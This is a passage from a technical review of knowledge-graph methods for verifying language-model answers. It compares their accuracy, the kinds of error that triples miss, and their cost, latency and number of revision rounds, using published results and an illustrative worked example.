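|---|---|---|---|
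| Nonsensical questions | 22.0 | 24.8 | 2.3 |
| None of the above | 22.0 | 19.7 | 21.0 |
| False confidence | 22.0 | 25.2 | 33.7 |

The two methods differ by only about three points, or roughly nine questions, which could be chance. KGARevion's identical score on all three tests is odd and may reflect a fault in the program. Lee and colleagues write that ReGraM did slightly worse on the nonsensical questions, but it scored slightly higher in their table.

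They reasonably suggest that ReGraM is weak on "none of the above" because restricting the model to retrieved facts may push it towards whichever option fits them best, even when no option is right. These results don't include the Reviewer's own precision or recall, which would require labels for the triples it checked.

### Errors that triples don't show

Even a verifier that judged every triple correctly would miss some false statements, because the conversion into triples can remove the part that makes them false or misleading:

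| What is lost | Statement | Triples that pass the check |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Yao Ming played for the Rockets in 2015. | (Yao Ming, played for, Houston Rockets) |
| Negation | Yao Ming never played for the Rockets. | (Yao Ming, played for, Houston Rockets) |
| Cause | Nixon resigned because of the Vietnam War. | (Richard Nixon, resigned in, 1974) |
| Omitted fact | This drug treats migraine. (It is dangerous with another drug the user takes.) | (drug, treats, migraine) |
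| Link between true facts | Einstein won the Nobel Prize for the theory of relativity. | (Einstein, received, Nobel Prize) and (Einstein, proposed, theory of relativity) |

Adding a fourth part to the triple can preserve dates and negations that would otherwise be lost. *AtomEval* (2026), a method for testing whether a reworded claim still asserts the same thing, uses this part to record negation, time, place, quantity, comparison and exclusivity. The verifier then needs a source with the same details. Wikidata often has dates, but an embedding of the bare triple would leave them out.

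SHARP made errors involving dates even though it could search the web. Ma and colleagues attribute 13 of its 63 errors in one Wikidata5M test set, and 6 of 128 in the matching FB15K-237 set, to mismatches of time or context. In one case, a triple placed the American football player Dat Nguyen in a Texas A&M team of 1930–1939, and SHARP rejected it because Nguyen was born in 1975. This counted as an error because the test set labels the triple as true, but SHARP's reasoning looks better than the label.

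On FactKG, ClaimPKG was right about 84.6% of claims with a negation and 90.3% of those that need a single triple. The figures were 92.5% and 97.4% for Opsahl's BERT, and 70.9% and 92.0% for KG-GPT. ClaimPKG and BERT both read the original sentence along with the evidence, so they still have the word "not" when they reach a verdict. A verifier that receives only the triples would rely on the extraction step to preserve the negation.

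Causes are harder to fit into a triple. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a procedure that restores missing causal, temporal and comparative relations when it splits an answer into claims. "Nixon resigned because of the Vietnam War" would then remain a single claim. But a knowledge graph is unlikely to have a triple about why Nixon resigned, so the claim would have to be checked against text.

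FActScore and other methods that check only what an answer contains can't detect an omission, because there is no claim to extract. If every statement in the answer about the migraine drug is true, the answer gets a perfect score. To catch the omission, a program would need a separate list of what a good answer must include, such as known drug interactions.

The Einstein example comes from Fang and colleagues. Both triples are true, but Einstein received the prize mainly for explaining the photoelectric effect. About 10.5% of the samples in their two main collections had errors of this kind, where the facts are true but the link between them is false. GCA, which compares each triple together with its neighbours, flagged 86.3% of a set of such errors. But the scores imply that the set contained no accurate passages, so this figure measures only recall, and the false alarm rate is unknown.

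A statement can also mislead even when the links are correct. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that mentions John's fight with Marilyn and their breakup. If John had decided to leave her before the fight, the sentence is literally true but wrongly suggests that the fight caused the breakup. Checking the individual facts would find no error.

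Splitting a statement into smaller claims can therefore improve verification or make it worse. *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence on splitting as mixed and finds no criterion in the literature that guarantees the pieces preserve the truth of the whole. Methods designed for one kind of claim can avoid some of these problems. The survey cites VeriFin, which checks financial claims against company filings and verifies the arithmetic with a logic program. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the methods it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92.

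## The extra computation and delay

A direct answer takes one call to the language model, in which a program sends a prompt and gets a reply. PG&AKV takes three, because the model writes the pseudo-triples, edits them and then answers. Each call uses the previous call's result, so they can't run at the same time. Between the first two calls, the program searches the graph once for each pseudo-triple. For 12 pseudo-triples, it retrieves up to 120 triples before pruning.

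Liu and colleagues report no timings for PG&AKV. Wang and colleagues say that Chain-of-Knowledge may need more calls than ordinary step-by-step prompting, but not how many. The best available estimate for both methods comes from counting their steps.

### Counting calls and stages

The price of an answer depends on all the work, while the delay depends only on the steps that have to wait for one another. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens. For one question,

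cost = sum over all calls of (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + searches × price per search

delay = sum over all stages of the slowest step in each stage

where a stage is a group of steps that can run at the same time. PG&AKV has four stages: writing, searching, editing and answering.

KGARevion makes many more calls, but most of them are short. It needs one to find the medical concepts, one per answer option to write one to three triples, one per triple to review it, two more for each rejected triple in every round of revision, and one to answer. With n options, m triples, at most k rounds of revision, and f₁ to fₖ for the number of rejected triples at the start of each round,

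calls = 2 + n + m + 2 × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ)

stages of calls = 4 + 2k

if the model revises each rejected triple in a separate call and writes one replacement. A question with four options takes 10 calls if the model writes one triple per option and the classifier accepts them all. It takes 90 if the model writes 12 triples and the classifier rejects every one in each of three rounds. But even those 90 calls form only ten stages, because the calls for different triples don't depend on each other.

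Chain-of-Knowledge makes another call only when an answer fails the check. If each attempt fails with probability q and the program allows N attempts,

average calls = 1 + q + q² + … + q^(N − 1)

which is 1.39 for a failure rate of 30% and three attempts. The check itself adds no calls to the language model, because it uses a lookup, TransR and a small sentence encoder.

ReGraM needs one call to classify the question, one to split it, at least one for each sub-question and one to combine the results. The model has to answer the sub-questions in order, because it receives its earlier answers along with each new sub-question.

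### One question through each method

This example uses a multiple-choice question with four options. The token counts are invented, but they roughly reflect the length of the published prompts. In KGARevion, the model writes eight triples, and the classifier rejects three, then accepts the revised versions. In Chain-of-Knowledge, the first answer fails the check and the second passes. ReGraM splits the question into three parts and finds enough facts for two.

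| Method | Step | Calls | Input tokens per call | Output tokens per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Answer | 1 | 150 | 100 |
| Chain-of-Knowledge | First attempt | 1 | 1,200 | 200 |
| | Second attempt | 1 | 1,300 | 200 |
| PG&AKV | Write 12 candidates | 1 | 1,500 | 600 |
| | Edit | 1 | 2,100 | 250 |
| | Answer | 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| KGARevion | Find concepts | 1 | 300 | 50 |
| | Write triples | 4 | 500 | 60 |
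| | Review | 8 | 150 | 1 |
| | Revise | 3 | 350 | 40 |
| | Review again | 3 | 150 | 1 |
| | Answer | 1 | 400 | 100 |
| ReGraM | Classify the question | 1 | 350 | 15 |
| | Split the question | 1 | 350 | 200 |
| | Answer two parts from the graph | 2 | 400 | 50 |
| | Propose triples for the third part | 1 | 350 | 60 |
| | Review | 2 | 150 | 1 |
| | Answer the third part | 1 | 350 | 120 |
| | Combine | 1 | 500 | 100 |

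Suppose each call takes half a second to start and then produces 100 tokens per second, and each round of searches or lookups takes 0.2 seconds. Input costs $1 per million tokens and output $5, and searches are free. The totals are then:

| Method | Calls | Delay, parallel where possible | Delay, one call at a time | Cost of 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | 1.5 s | 1.5 s | $0.65 |
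| Chain-of-Knowledge | 2 | 5.4 s | 5.4 s | $4.50 |
| PG&AKV | 3 | 11.2 s | 11.2 s | $9.35 |
| KGARevion | 20 | 5.9 s | 15.6 s | $8.01 |
| ReGraM | 9 | 9.7 s | 10.9 s | $5.99 |

The number of calls does not reliably predict the delay. KGARevion makes 20 calls but can finish in about half the time of PG&AKV, because most of its replies are very short. PG&AKV spends 6.5 of its 11.2 seconds on the first step, where the model writes a plan and a page of Cypher code. If the model wrote the 12 triples directly, at about 15 tokens each, it would finish 4.2 seconds sooner, but it would no longer write a plan.

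Many current models also write out their reasoning before they reply. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning in every call, a direct answer would take 11.5 seconds and PG&AKV would take 41.2 seconds. PG&AKV would then take under four times as long as a direct answer, down from about seven times, but the extra wait would grow from 10 seconds to nearly 30.

A fair test compares a checking method with other methods that cost the same. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, PG&AKV did better than a vote over three answers, which also takes three calls, although shorter ones. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a vote over ten answers did better than checking. At the prices above, ten answers in the Chain-of-Knowledge format would cost $22 per 1,000 questions, about five times as much as one answer with a retry. But the ten answers can run in parallel and finish in 2.5 seconds, so voting suits a user who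 cares more about delay than price.

### Measured times

Lee and colleagues report that ReGraM reduced latency by 46% compared with KGARevion across seven medical benchmarks. Their detailed results show that the reduction applies only to multiple-choice questions:

| Question type | KGARevion | ReGraM |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 1.85 s | 1.00 s |
| Short answer | 3.26 s | 3.90 s |

ReGraM was 20% slower than KGARevion on short-answer questions. Lee and colleagues attribute this to verification. Another likely reason is that KGARevion does less work on questions without answer options, because it doesn't have to write a separate set of triples for each option.

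One second is surprisingly short for a method that makes at least four calls in sequence, including one in which the model writes out an analysis of the question. At 100 tokens per second, the model could write only 100 tokens across all the calls. Lee and colleagues may have processed many questions at once and divided the total time by the number of questions. The figure would then measure how many questions a machine can handle in a given time, and a single user would wait longer. They ran a compressed, 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B but don't name the hardware. They give no time for Llama 3.1 on its own, so the results don't show how much delay either method adds to a direct answer.

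SHARP, the verifier that plans its own search, probably needs much more computation. It can take ten rounds to check one triple, and each round's prompt includes everything from the earlier rounds. If the first prompt has 2,000 tokens and each round adds 500, ten rounds require 42,500 input tokens. Twelve triples would then require 510,000, over 100 times as many as PG&AKV uses in the example. Many triples would need fewer rounds, but Ma and colleagues consider SHARP better suited to selective checks or audits under human supervision, partly because of the computation it requires.

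### Checking only the uncertain claims

Checking fewer claims is an obvious way to save time. Niu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Self-Refinement-Enhanced Knowledge Retrieval*, built a system called Re-KGR that checks a claim only if the model seemed uncertain when writing it. One measure of uncertainty is entropy, which depends on the probabilities p that the model gave to each possible next token:

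entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

If the model gives Shanghai a probability of 90% and Beijing 10%, the entropy is 0.33, using natural logarithms, and it rises to 0.69 if each gets 50%. Re-KGR looks for tokens whose entropy is unusually high for the sentence. It can also use the probability of the most likely token, or the difference between the predictions of the model's last layer and those of earlier layers.

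The model then lists all the triples in its answer, and the program keeps those that contain an uncertain word. The program adds synonyms, searches two medical knowledge graphs and replaces any triple that doesn't match the evidence well enough. Niu and colleagues tested this on medical questions with LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, and with DoLa, which makes the same model more factual by contrasting its layers. GPT-4 scored the answers from 0 to 1.

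| Model | Claims checked | Search time per question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | – | 0.527 |
| LLaMA-7B | All | 64.88 s | 0.518 |
| LLaMA-7B | Uncertain | 16.14 s | 0.537 |
| DoLa | None | – | 0.591 |
| DoLa | All | 71.29 s | 0.600 |
| DoLa | Uncertain, by entropy | 26.13 s | 0.610 |
| DoLa | Uncertain, by layers | 14.13 s | 0.604 |

Selecting claims cut the search time by 63–80%. The overall saving must be smaller, because these times leave out writing the answer and extracting its triples, which Re-KGR has to do in full with or without selection. Even the shortest search took 14 seconds, perhaps because the synonyms multiply the number of queries.

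The scores rose slightly when Re-KGR checked fewer claims, and with LLaMA-7B, checking every claim produced lower scores than leaving the answers unchecked. Niu and colleagues suggest that the full check tried to correct triples that had been badly extracted. For example, from an answer about the symptoms of breast cancer, a model might extract a triple that lists breast cancer as one of its own symptoms.

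The replacement rule may be a bigger problem. If no retrieved triple is similar enough to the claim, Re-KGR replaces the claim with the most similar triple. A true claim that the graph doesn't cover can therefore be replaced by a loosely related fact, while a claim that gives the wrong birthplace closely resembles the correct triple and would probably pass. Checking fewer claims could well improve the answers with a verifier like this, but with a better verifier it might make them less accurate.

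The main risk of selecting claims this way is that a model can be confidently wrong, in which case the entropy is low and the claim escapes the check. The share of false claims caught is

share of false claims selected × share of those that the verifier catches

so a verifier that catches 90% of the false claims it receives will catch only 63% overall if the selection passes on 70% of them. Niu and colleagues don't report how many false claims their selection missed. Re-KGR also needs the model's token probabilities, and the layer comparison needs access to its internal layers, which commercial providers generally don't offer.

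### Smaller verifiers, batches and stored results

A small trained verifier needs less computation for each check because it has fewer parameters and replies with a single word. It saves the most when the answering model takes a lot of computation to run. However, the verifier needs training first. Su and colleagues trained KGARevion's classifier on four H100 processors and searched over four LoRA sizes and four batch sizes, which could mean up to 16 training runs. A new graph or subject would require more training.

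Checking several claims in one call saves money because the instructions are sent only once. Suppose the instructions and examples take 1,000 tokens, and each of 12 claims takes 90 tokens, including its evidence. One call then has 2,080 input tokens, while 12 separate calls have 13,080 in total. But the separate calls can run in parallel, and each writes only one triple, so they would finish sooner. They might also be more accurate, since an editor can overlook triples when it has many to correct.

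Both the prompts and the verdicts can be cached, or stored for reuse. PG&AKV's worked examples are the same for every question, and many providers charge less for repeated input. In the example above, about 2,950 of PG&AKV's 4,600 input tokens would be repeated. If they cost a tenth of the normal price, the total cost would fall by 28%. Caching the prompts shouldn't affect accuracy, because the model still receives the same prompt.

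Storing verdicts is riskier. A program can reuse a verdict on Yao Ming's birthplace for years, but a verdict on the Vision Pro's chip became outdated when Apple released a new version. A wrong verdict would also affect every later question that involves the same claim. The program could limit both problems by setting an expiry date for each relation and deleting stored verdicts when the underlying entry changes.

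A local copy of the knowledge base avoids network delays and public services' request limits, and it lets the program run all its searches at once. But the copy takes up storage and needs regular updates. Storing and updating it is easy for a small graph such as PrimeKG and much harder for all of Wikidata. Faster searches would probably save little time in PG&AKV anyway, since searching takes only 0.2 of the 11.2 seconds in the example.

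### Stopping after one revision

A method can also make fewer calls by revising rejected triples only once. The table gives KGARevion's average accuracy over the seven test sets, calculated from Su and colleagues' results.

| Model and question type | No revision | Up to 1 round | Up to 2 rounds | Up to 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, with options | 51.7 | 55.6 | 55.2 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, without options | 54.6 | 56.4 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
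| Llama 3.1 8B, with options | 52.7 | 58.3 | 56.1 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without options | 57.0 | 57.7 | 57.0 | 57.6 |

The first round of revision accounts for most of the improvement. Allowing a second round raised the average in only one of the four rows, and allowing a third removed nearly all of that gain. Revision hardly mattered for Llama 3.1 without options, which scored 45.1% on MedDDx-Expert with either no revision or three rounds.

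Su and colleagues conclude that one round is best for multiple-choice questions, while harder or open-ended questions benefit from more. The averages support this only partly. When the questions included answer options, one round gave the highest score in 7 of the 14 combinations of model and test set. Without options, a second round helped Llama 3 but not Llama 3.1.

Each added round changed Llama 3.1's accuracy on the multiple-choice version of MedDDx-Expert by far more than the random variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about half a point. The reason is unclear, so anyone using KGARevion should test different numbers of rounds on their own questions.

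Extra rounds add no computation or delay when the classifier has already accepted every triple. Otherwise, each round adds about 1.6 seconds in the example, even if only one triple needs revising. One round therefore seems a sensible default, with more only if tests on similar questions show a benefit.

ReGraM's sub-questions show a similar pattern. Lee and colleagues varied the maximum number of reasoning steps and measured accuracy on the short-answer version of MedDDx-Expert:

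| Maximum steps | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 14.8% | 20.8% | 20.3% | 21.0% | 18.0% |

The benefit of going from one step to three is somewhat uncertain, because the one-step score is identical to KGARevion's score on the same test and may be a copy of it. Beyond three steps, accuracy barely changed and then fell. Since the steps run one after another, running all seven on a question would take more than twice as long as running three, for a gain of 0.2 points.
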